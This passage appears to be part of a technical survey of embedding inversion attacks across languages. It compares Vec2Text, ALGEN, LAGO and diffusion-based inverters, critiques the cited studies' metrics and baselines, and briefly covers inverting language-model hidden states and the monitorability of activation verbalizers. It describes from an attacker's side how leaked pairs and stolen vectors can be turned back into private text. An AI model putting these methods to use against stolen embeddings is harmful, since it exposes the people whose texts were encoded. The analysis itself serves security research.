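Training an inverter on four languages at once lowers BLEU slightly for Spanish and French and much more for German and English. Nearly all of the loss arises during correction, since the multilingual inverter's first guesses had a higher BLEU than the single-language inverter's in every language except English. The multilingual inverter was also trained on at most two-fifths as much text in each language, which may explain part of the loss.

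English did worst although it had the most training data. An inverter for the same encoder recovered 35% of English texts exactly when trained and tested on Natural Questions, so the language itself is not the reason. Tokenization may explain part of the gap between the languages. T5, the model that writes the reconstructions, has a vocabulary made mostly for English and splits French or Spanish words into more pieces, so 32 tokens in those languages contain fewer words to recover.

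The kind of text an inverter is trained on affects its BLEU score more than whether it is trained on one language or four. An inverter trained on Natural Questions had a BLEU of 81 on that collection, while the English inverter trained on news and everyday texts had 15 and the multilingual one had 11.

### Which languages come out best

In *Against All Odds*, Chen, Biswas and colleagues (2024) kept the encoder but replaced T5 with mT5, a similar model trained on about a hundred languages. They trained a separate inverter for each of 12 languages and also ran tests on eight languages that none of the inverters had been trained on. The 20 languages cover eight families and 12 scripts. All the texts came from web pages and were 32 tokens long.

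The table shows results for the 12 trained languages after 50 rounds of correction, except for Punjabi, where it shows the first guess because the corrector failed. The third column is each language's share of mT5's own training data, as listed in *Large Language Models are Easily Confused* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2024).

| Language (script) | Training texts | Share of mT5 data | Token F1 | BLEU |
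|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kazakh (Cyrillic) | 1 million | 0.65% | 65.7 | 44.5 |
| Mongolian (Cyrillic) | 1 million | 0.62% | 64.7 | 43.6 |
| German (Latin) | 1 million | 3.05% | 61.9 | 31.4 |
| Punjabi (Gurmukhi) | 600,000 | 0.37% | 59.7 | 31.1 |
| Hindi (Devanagari) | 600,000 | 1.21% | 55.8 | 22.3 |
| Urdu (Arabic) | 600,000 | 0.61% | 54.7 | 25.0 |
| Turkish (Latin) | 1 million | 1.93% | 50.4 | 24.5 |
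| Arabic (Arabic) | 1 million | 1.66% | 48.2 | 22.9 |
| Gujarati (Gujarati) | 600,000 | 0.43% | 48.2 | 22.4 |
| Hebrew (Hebrew) | 1 million | 1.06% | 45.1 | 18.8 |
| Chinese (Chinese) | 1 million | 1.67% | 29.2 | 17.5 |
| Japanese (Japanese) | 1 million | 1.92% | 9.6 | 8.6 |

The two languages written in Cyrillic score highest. Chen, Biswas and colleagues also describe the Arabic script as especially vulnerable to inversion, but Arabic itself is in the lower half of the table. The amount of training text does not explain the order, since Hindi and Urdu have a higher F1 than Turkish, Arabic and Hebrew despite having 40% less text.

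The very low scores for Chinese and Japanese are probably a measurement error. The study counts an average of 2.9 words per Japanese text and 5.8 per Chinese text, compared with 17.3 for German, but 32 tokens of Japanese should contain far more than three words. Neither language puts spaces between words, so the software may have treated whole clauses as single words. If so, one wrong character would make a whole clause count as wrong. The study's Rouge scores are too inconsistent to confirm this. For Hebrew, one encoder has an F1 of 38 and a Rouge of 3, while another has an F1 of 45 and a Rouge of 93.

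The encoder's coverage of a language also affects how much text can be recovered. Reconstructions of German texts had an F1 of 62 from multilingual-e5's embeddings and 42 from GTR's, probably because GTR was trained only on English and preserves less of a German text. Encoders made for Hebrew and Chinese also leaked less than multilingual-e5, with an F1 of 38 against 45 for Hebrew and 22 against 29 for Chinese. In English, however, multilingual-e5 leaked less than GTR. On Natural Questions, Vec2Text recovered 35% of texts exactly from multilingual-e5's embeddings and 82% from GTR's.

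Differences in training can outweigh differences between languages. In the four-language study, German texts were recovered from multilingual-e5 embeddings with an F1 of 86, about 25 points higher than in the table. This gap is larger than the one between Kazakh and Hebrew. That study used T5 and trained on at least three times as much text, of a different kind.

### Adding a second language

Chen, Biswas and colleagues also trained inverters on pairs of languages. Pairs that shared a script or family usually did better than either language alone, and training with Arabic doubled Urdu's BLEU from 25 to 50. When they paired Kazakh and Turkish with unrelated Indo-Aryan languages, the family that includes Hindi and Urdu, Kazakh did worse than it had alone. They conclude that a shared script or family matters more than the extra text. Yu and colleagues make a similar assumption in LAGO, which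 uses similarity between languages to compensate for a shortage of leaked pairs.

The comparison is unfair to Kazakh and Turkish, however. The related pairs used each language's full training set, while the unrelated pairs used equal amounts of both languages, apparently 600,000 texts each. Kazakh and Turkish therefore lost 40% of their own texts. The Indo-Aryan languages had only 600,000 to begin with and lost nothing, so their BLEU scores are better evidence:

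| Language | Alone | With another Indo-Aryan language | With Kazakh | With Turkish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarati | 22.4 | 24.2–30.3 | 29.8 | 28.2 |
| Hindi | 22.3 | 27.9–28.9 | 24.0 | 28.6 |
| Urdu | 25.0 | 31.4–33.0 | failed | 31.8 |

Turkish helps all three languages about as much as a related language does, so most of the improvement seems to come from the additional text or the longer training that came with it. The exception is Urdu with Arabic, which gained 25 points, while other partners added six to eight. Arabic contributed a million texts instead of 600,000, but this is unlikely to explain such a large difference. The shared script and the many Arabic words in Urdu probably helped.

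Two of the correctors failed completely. The one for Punjabi turned first guesses with an F1 of 60 into text with an F1 of 0.03, and the one for Kazakh and Urdu failed in the same way in both languages. The Kazakh–Urdu failure was in training the inverter, since the vectors came from the same encoder as before and the inverter trained on Kazakh alone inverts them well. Chen, Biswas and colleagues cite this result as a sign of greater robustness against inversion, but an attacker would train another inverter.

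### Are lower-resource languages more exposed?

*Against All Odds* concludes that inversion disproportionately threatens lower-resource languages, those with little text available for training. Chen, Li and colleagues support this with a rank correlation of −0.59 between a language's share of mT5's training data and the inverter's BLEU score in that language, for languages the inverter trained on. Their calculation includes inverters trained on pairs of languages, and the four Indo-Aryan languages each appear in five or six pairs, while German, Hebrew, Chinese, Japanese and Mongolian each appear in one. Since training on a second language usually raises the score, this imbalance probably strengthens the correlation.

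For the 12 single-language results above, the correlation is only −0.29, and it shrinks to −0.10 without Chinese and Japanese. With so few languages, neither figure is distinguishable from zero. German has the largest share of mT5's data and the third-highest BLEU, while Gujarati has the second-smallest share and a BLEU below Arabic's.

Kazakh and Mongolian may also score high because their test texts share more stock phrases with the training texts, since smaller languages have fewer websites. A random-vector baseline for each language would test this.

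The evidence shows that having little text available in a language does not protect that language from inversion. Inverters for Hindi, Urdu and Punjabi, trained on 600,000 web texts per language, recovered more than half of the words.

### Reconstructions in the wrong language

An inverter sometimes produces text in a different language from the original, or in a mix of languages, which researchers call language confusion. It mainly affects languages outside the inverter's training data. In one example from *Against All Odds*, an inverter trained on German turned an Arabic text into a mostly coherent German sentence with an English term. English also appears often because models such as mT5 were trained on so much of it. Chen and colleagues observed the same tendency with ALGEN.

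To measure confusion, Chen, Li and colleagues run language-identification software on each line or word of the output and calculate the share p(x) of each language x. They divide the languages into an expected set, X₁, and an unexpected set, X₂, and compute

H_C = −Σ_{x in X₁} (1 − p(x)) log p(x) − Σ_{x in X₂} p(x) log p(x)

The score is zero if all the output is in one expected language. For inverters, the expected languages are those of the training data and of the original text. This choice has odd consequences, as their figures for an inverter trained on Hindi show. The last column applies the formula with natural logarithms, leaving out languages with no detected text:

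| Original text | Output in Hindi | Output in the original's language | Output in English | H_C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 38% | 37% | 15% | 1.69 |
| Arabic | 31% | none detected | 62% | 1.23 |
| Hebrew | 94% | none detected | 2% | 0.19 |

Hebrew has by far the lowest confusion score, although almost all the output is in Hindi. German has the highest, although it is the only case where much of the output is in the right language. A low score therefore means that the inverter keeps to one expected language, which may be the wrong one. The finding that lower-resource languages cause less confusion needs caution for the same reason. The software also makes mistakes, labelling 3% to 4% of the output in all three cases as Marathi, which uses the same script as Hindi and is easy to mistake for it in short fragments.

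For languages outside the training data, BLEU tends to be lower when line-level confusion is higher (rank correlation −0.48). Chen, Li and colleagues found no significant relation for languages in the training data. The first correlation is partly automatic, because BLEU gives almost no credit for a correct sentence in the wrong language, apart from names and numbers.

### Scoring after translation

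Chen, Lent and Bjerva addressed this problem by translating each reconstruction into the original's language before scoring it. For the English original "Report: Trump once asked then-acting FBI director Andrew Mccabe about his 2016 vote", an inverter trained on German produced a mostly German version with the same names and year. Its word-level Rouge-L score is 0.59. Machine translation into English raises the score to 0.85, which is a fairer measure of what leaked.

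The example also contains both an inverter error and a translation error. The inverter wrote *während* ("during") where the original has "about", and the translation reproduced this mistake. The inverter also wrote *damals* ("at that time"), which corresponds to "then" in the original, but the translator dropped it. The final score therefore penalizes the inverter for a word it had recovered.

Other translation errors are harder to see. A perfect German reconstruction has several valid English translations, most of which would not match the original word for word. A translator may also hide a poor reconstruction by turning garbled text into a fluent sentence. Translating the original into the output language and back would give a rough estimate of the highest score to expect.

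Translation changed the average scores by very different amounts. For an English inverter applied to Spanish texts, BLEU rose from 4.3 to 12.4 out of 100, though most of the text was still not recovered. For German texts, it rose only from 5.6 to 6.7. With GTR as the encoder, translation lowered the scores for all three languages tested, including French, which fell from 9.9 to 9.3. The translator probably changed some French words that the inverter had already recovered correctly.

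Comparing embeddings avoids translation, but multilingual-e5 gives almost any pair of texts a high cosine similarity. The English inverter's untranslated outputs had cosines of 0.91 to 0.95 with the originals, despite BLEU scores of about 5. Even the output of the failed Punjabi corrector had a cosine of 0.72.

### Inverters for current encoders

There is not yet a comparable breakdown by language for newer multilingual encoders. In *Embedding Inversion via Conditional Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Xiao (2026) trained inverters for three of these encoders: Qwen3-Embedding, EmbeddingGemma and jina-embeddings-v3. Each was trained on 2 million multilingual web texts of 32 tokens.

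These inverters do not have to write from left to right. They start with 32 masked positions, predict all the tokens at once, and refine the text over several steps. The stolen embedding e enters at every layer by rescaling and shifting the layer's normalised vectors:

AdaLN(h) = γ(e, t) · (h − μ)/σ + β(e, t)

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the numbers in h, and t is the fraction of the text still masked. Small networks compute γ and β from e and t, so a different embedding changes how the whole model processes the text.

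Xiao reports token accuracy only on the inverters' own training data, where it was 76% to 81%. A model given no embedding scored 2.1%, so the embeddings clearly contribute, though some of the accuracy may be memorisation. The multilingual test used one sentence translated into ten languages, including Chinese, Arabic and Korean. With the best decoding method for each encoder, the average cosine between the original and the reconstruction was 0.72 for jina-embeddings-v3, 0.62 for EmbeddingGemma and 0.59 for Qwen3-Embedding. These averages don't show which languages the inverters handle well, and they are hard to judge without the cosine for unrelated texts. For jina-embeddings-v3 and EmbeddingGemma, generating one token at a time from left to right worked best.

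Xiao describes this attack as needing less access than ALGEN because it uses only the stolen vector after training. But each new encoder requires a new inverter and embeddings of 2 million texts, compared with about 1,000 leaked pairs for ALGEN. Elaasar and Lopes compared kinds of text rather than languages, so the most detailed evidence on differences between languages still comes from the 2024 experiments on multilingual-e5.

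## Applying an inverter to a language it was not trained on

Training an inverter for every language takes time and training data, and an attacker may not know which languages a stolen database contains. An English inverter might work on vectors of French text, because multilingual encoders tend to place a sentence near its translations. The inverter would then write the French text's meaning in English, which the attacker may prefer.

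### How close translations have to be

*Massively Multilingual Sentence Embeddings for Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Transfer and Beyond* (2018) presents LASER, an encoder designed to give translations similar embeddings. The same network encodes every language, without any input that identifies the language, while the decoder receives a code for the language it should produce. This setup encourages the encoder to represent what translations have in common.

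In *T-Modules*, Duquenne, Gong and colleagues (2022) trained a decoder only to turn LASER's vectors of English sentences back into those sentences, so it was in effect an English inverter for LASER. When they gave it vectors of Japanese sentences, its English output had a BLEU of 5.5 out of 100 against the correct translations. They then trained a new Japanese encoder to place each sentence near LASER's vector for its English translation. With the same decoder, BLEU rose to 22.5. The new encoder also started from a different pretrained model, so closeness to the English vectors may not explain the whole gain.

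With new encoders of this kind for seven languages, the English-only decoder scored 41.9 for French and 40.7 for German, compared with 45.5 and 44.7 for M2M-100, a translation system with 12 billion parameters. The gap was larger for Mongolian, where the decoder scored 13.0 and M2M-100 scored 20.9. Adding German–English translations to the decoder's training raised its scores for every language, not only German, and its Mongolian score rose to 19.4.

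Encoders differ greatly in how well they match translations. In *Omnilingual SONAR*, Janeiro, Huguet Cabot and colleagues (2026) measured how often the English sentence closest to a sentence in another language is not its translation. The table gives these error rates in percent. The decoys are English sentences that closely resemble the correct translation, and the last column uses Bible verses.

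| Encoder | 80 languages | 80 languages, with decoys | 1,560 languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| multilingual-e5-large | 0.3 | 22.3 | 72.4 |
| EmbeddingGemma | 9.0 | 44.4 | 84.5 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B | 13.3 | 60.4 | 85.4 |
| OmniSONAR | 0.1 | 3.0 | 3.9 |

The first three are general-purpose encoders, while OmniSONAR was trained explicitly to bring translations together. The decoy column is the most relevant to inversion, because an English inverter will probably get details wrong if a foreign sentence's vector often lies closer to that of a slightly wrong English sentence than to that of the right one. The general-purpose encoders fail for most of the 1,560 languages even without decoys.

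### ALGEN across four languages

Chen and colleagues tested ALGEN on English, French, German and Spanish search passages from mMARCO. They trained one inverter per language and fitted the linear map to 1,000 leaked pairs, apparently in the same language as the stolen texts. The table gives Rouge-L scores out of 100 for T5's vectors. Where the inverter was trained on a different language from the text's, the second figure is the score after the output was machine-translated into the text's language.

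| Inverter's language | English texts | French texts | German texts | Spanish texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 29.3 | 12.6 → 15.2 | 5.5 → 6.2 | 13.3 → 13.6 |
| French | 8.7 → 12.0 | 31.0 | 2.4 → 3.7 | 13.7 → 14.6 |
| German | 15.7 → 15.8 | 15.6 → 15.6 | 13.0 | 16.6 → 16.7 |
| Spanish | 6.6 → 11.1 | 11.3 → 12.4 | 2.2 → 3.1 | 31.8 |
| Same as the text's, on the attacker's own vectors | 54.5 | 52.8 | 24.8 | 54.0 |

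For English, French and Spanish texts, an inverter trained on another language scores less than half as high as one trained on the text's own language, unless that other language is German. Translation recovers little of the loss. In the one published example, a French phrase about an organic compound containing only carbon became "a chemical compound composed of carbon". Its word-level Rouge-L is zero before translation and 40 after. The average gain for French texts with the English inverter is only 2.6 points, so such large gains are probably uncommon.

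Chen and colleagues give no random-vector baseline for this table. Random vectors scored between 5.0 and 12.4 on their four English datasets, but English output shares far fewer words with a French text than with an English one. Yu and colleagues' test of privacy noise on short sentences gives a rough floor for this case. After the noise was added, the cosines between the converted vectors and the correct ones were mostly close to zero. An English inverter then scored 13 to 14 on English texts, 1 to 2.5 on French and Spanish, and about 1 or less on German.

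Yu and colleagues conclude that attacks across languages are more sensitive to noise. But the English score was also no better than chance, since random vectors score 12.4 on the same kind of English text. The noise apparently removed all the useful information in every language, and the scores differ because the amount of word overlap expected by chance differs between languages.

Another result from the same paper suggests that the baseline for the French score of 12.6 is higher than the floor of 2. With only ten French pairs, ALGEN scored 10.1 on French texts, compared with 12.1 for 1,000 pairs. Ten pairs reduce every stolen vector to a mixture of ten others, which can contain little about the particular text. The inverter may write common French words whenever a vector resembles those of French texts, since its underlying language model can also produce some French. If so, most of the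 12 points do not come from the stolen text. A fair test would be to give the inverter the vectors of unrelated French texts.

### The odd German results

For all five target encoders, the German inverter does worse on German texts than on English, French or Spanish ones. It also scores 24.8 on the attacker's own German vectors, less than half of what the other inverters reach in their own languages, so the conversion cannot be the only cause. Either its training went badly or the German test texts are unusually hard. The other inverters score very low on German texts, which fits the second explanation, though those scores may also reflect German's lower chance overlap.

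Neither explains why this weak inverter beats the French and Spanish ones on English texts. Translating the output adds 3 to 4 points when the French or Spanish inverter is used on English texts, but it changes the German inverter's scores by less than half a point for every encoder. Translation should help German sentences similarly, so this inverter's output was probably not mainly German, possibly because its training data was mixed. Chen and colleagues do not discuss the anomaly or print any of the inverter's output, so its scores are poor evidence that inversion transfers from German to other languages.

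### Which encoder has to be multilingual

The number of languages the target encoder covers makes surprisingly little difference. Chen and colleagues list GTR as English-only and mT5 as covering 102 languages, yet the English inverter scores 10.5 on French texts encoded by GTR and 12.3 on those encoded by mT5. A French inverter scores higher on GTR's French vectors (24.0) than an English inverter does on GTR's English vectors (19.2).

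The way ALGEN fits its map explains this. The map converts the target encoder's vector for a French text into the vector that FLAN-T5, the attacker's encoder, produces for the same text. Even a perfect map would therefore give the English inverter a vector for French text. The target encoder only has to preserve information about the text, and whether the inverter can decode the mapped vector depends on how close FLAN-T5 places French to English.

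The attacker controls that encoder and so has ways to close the gap. One is to translate the leaked French texts into English and fit the map to the attacker's vectors for the translations. Duquenne and colleagues did something similar with their Japanese encoder, though with far more data. Another is to choose an encoder that already aligns languages well, such as OmniSONAR. Its decoder writes English from a single vector, and for the 1,560 Bible languages its output scored 41.3 out of 100 on chrF++, a measure of shared characters and words. The 27-billion-parameter language model Gemma 3 scored 26.3 when it translated the original text. OmniSONAR learned its languages from translations, so this is not transfer to an unseen language, but an attacker could still benefit from it. Neither Chen and colleagues nor Yu and colleagues tried either approach.

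### LAGO: fitting the maps of several languages together

ALGEN fits each language's map separately. LAGO, the extension by Yu and colleagues, lets languages with few leaked pairs borrow from one another:

1. The attacker trains an inverter on one language, usually English, as in ALGEN.
2. The attacker collects between 10 and 1,000 leaked pairs in each of seven languages: English, German, Dutch, French, Spanish, Italian and Portuguese.
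3. A graph links every two languages whose distance is below a threshold. One version measures distance by vocabulary, using the ASJP database of word lists, and another by syntax, using a resource called lang2vec.
4. The attacker fits one map per language, all at the same time, and keeps the maps of linked languages similar.
5. The attacker converts each stolen vector with the map for its language and passes it to the inverter.

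Let E_V,i and E_A,i hold the target's and the attacker's vectors for the leaked texts in language i, and let Wᵢ be that language's map. The first variant of step 4 sets a hard limit on differences:

minimize Σᵢ ½(‖E_A,i − E_V,i Wᵢ‖² + λ‖Wᵢ‖²)

subject to |Wᵢ − Wⱼ| ≤ ε in every entry, for all linked languages i and j

Suppose that one entry would be 0.30 for French and 0.34 for Spanish if the attacker fitted the maps separately, and that the two languages' pairs constrain it equally strongly. With ε = 0.01, the value Yu and colleagues used, the entries become 0.315 and 0.325. The second variant has no fixed limit and instead adds a penalty to the objective:

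η Σᵢ Σⱼ ‖Wᵢ − Wⱼ‖₁

where j runs over the languages linked to i, and ‖·‖₁ adds up the absolute differences between entries. With a very large ε or with η = 0, the languages separate and LAGO becomes ALGEN with regularisation. At the other extreme, ε = 0, all connected languages share one map fitted to their pooled pairs.

The table shows Rouge-L for French texts with an English inverter, before any translation.

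| Pairs per language | 10 | 100 | 300 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALGEN | 10.1 | 10.5 | 10.2 | 12.1 |
| ALGEN with regularisation | 10.1 | 10.6 | 10.4 | 11.9 |
| LAGO, hard limit | 10.1 | 11.1 | 12.3 | 12.5 |
| LAGO, penalty | 10.9 | 11.6 | 11.5 | 12.3 |

The better variant scores 0.4 to 2.1 points higher than ALGEN. Yu and colleagues describe this as an improvement of 10% to 20%, including with ten pairs, but the table shows at most 8% for ten pairs and about 3% for 1,000. They report no margins of error, but the gains are probably not just noise, because they are fairly consistent across the other languages and two more encoders, ada-002 and E5-small. The gains are too small to make the reconstructions much more useful. With 500 Dutch pairs, Rouge-L rose from 5.7 to 6.7.

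LAGO also uses more leaked data than ALGEN in this comparison. It reaches 12.3 on French with 2,100 pairs, 300 in each of seven languages, while ALGEN reaches 12.1 with 1,000 French pairs. An attacker would benefit from LAGO only if the leak covered several languages.

### Does the similarity graph matter?

Yu and colleagues conclude that similarity between languages is a key factor. Their experiments show that sharing helps, but not that similarity is the reason, because they did not test a single map fitted to all the pairs, a graph linking every language, or a random graph. All seven languages are fairly closely related, so the tests do not show whether Japanese or Arabic pairs would help as much.

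Pairs in any language might help to determine the map that converts one encoder's coordinates into another's. If both encoders represent all languages in the same way, the correct map is the same for every language. Pairs in related languages are more useful only to the extent that the map varies with vocabulary or grammar.

The two graphs measure different things but gave much the same results, which is some evidence against a large role for similarity. In Yu and colleagues' example distances, French is closer in syntax to English (0.46) than to Italian (0.55), although French and Italian both descend from Latin. Both distances exceed the threshold of 0.45, so the syntax graph does not link French directly to either language.

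LAGO's largest gain may come simply from stabilising the least-squares map that ALGEN fits. ALGEN's cosine for French falls from 0.872 with 100 pairs to 0.861 with 300, then rises to 0.899 with 1,000. Least squares often behaves like this as the number of pairs approaches the number of dimensions, because the map starts to fit noise in the sample. Anything that stabilises the map should help in this range. The regularised version of ALGEN is a weak control for this effect, because Yu and colleagues report only one value of λ, 0.01, and a larger value might have stabilised the map more.

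Yu and colleagues also note that an English inverter does better on German texts than a Spanish one. They suggest that distance in the graph could contribute, since Spanish and German are two links apart, but they acknowledge that the same difference appears in ALGEN, which has no graph.

### Three languages that can differ

A test across languages can change the language of the inverter's training data, of the leaked pairs or of the stolen texts. Using French as the example of a second language, the main combinations are:

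| Inverter | Leaked pairs | Stolen texts | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | French | French | ALGEN |
| English | French | French | ALGEN |
| English | Seven languages, including French | French | LAGO |
| English | English | French | None |
| French | English | French | None |

ALGEN's results across languages are therefore for an attacker who already has 1,000 leaked texts in the victim's language. Such an attacker could usually also train an inverter in that language, which requires only public text, and would score about twice as high on French or Spanish as with an English inverter. An English inverter is more useful to an attacker who does not know the language or who has very little text in it.

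The fourth row may be the more realistic threat. For example, a company's English documents might leak to an attacker who also holds vectors of its French ones. With fewer pairs than dimensions, every converted vector is a mixture of the attacker's vectors for the leaked English texts, so the target encoder's treatment of translations does matter here. If the encoder places a French text near its English translation, the mixture should resemble the one for the translation, and the inverter would receive the kind of vector it was trained on. English pairs might then even work better than French ones. If the encoder separates the languages, the inverter would probably produce a fluent English sentence about something else.

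Vec2Text involves only two languages, because its inverter learns directly from the target encoder's vectors. The experiments on four European languages applied inverters trained on one language to the others, and Chen and colleagues extended such tests to 20 languages in *Against All Odds*. These tests come closest to the fourth row, but they don't require converting vectors between encoders. Elaasar and Lopes's 2026 tests of newer commercial encoders used only English texts.

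### Hidden states

Language models also share some of their internal representations across languages. *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* (2025) reports that activating a single plural feature makes a model predict plural verbs in different languages. The sharing is incomplete. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) cites one study in which the directions linked to refusing a request were nearly parallel across 14 languages, and another in which the English refusal signal carried over only weakly to four African languages. An inverter trained on English would therefore probably recover more of the text from French hidden states than from those of a language with little training data. No one seems to have tested this by training an inverter on hidden states from text in one language and applying it to those from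 another.

Verbalizers provide indirect evidence, since *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* notes that they mostly write in English. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) studied early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 that sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In five such transcripts, with replies in Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish, the descriptions of the hidden states mentioned the reply language well before the model used it. The verbalizer could thus detect which language the model would use, but the prompts were in English.

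In another test, the reconstructor, the half of the autoencoder that turns text back into a vector, received the descriptions translated into French. Reconstruction became only slightly worse, so the reconstructor can handle a language other than the one it mainly trained on. An inverter would have to do the opposite and turn a foreign text's vector into words.

An activation oracle that Blasi Núñez and colleagues trained on Qwen2.5-7B correctly answered 92.5% of questions about a text's language, compared with 50% by chance. It had not been trained on this task, though its training may have included texts in those languages. Identifying a language also requires much less information than recovering a sentence.

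An attacker who can use SipIt avoids this problem, because SipIt is not trained on any language. Nikolaou and colleagues used it to recover sequences of random tokens, which are not text in any language.
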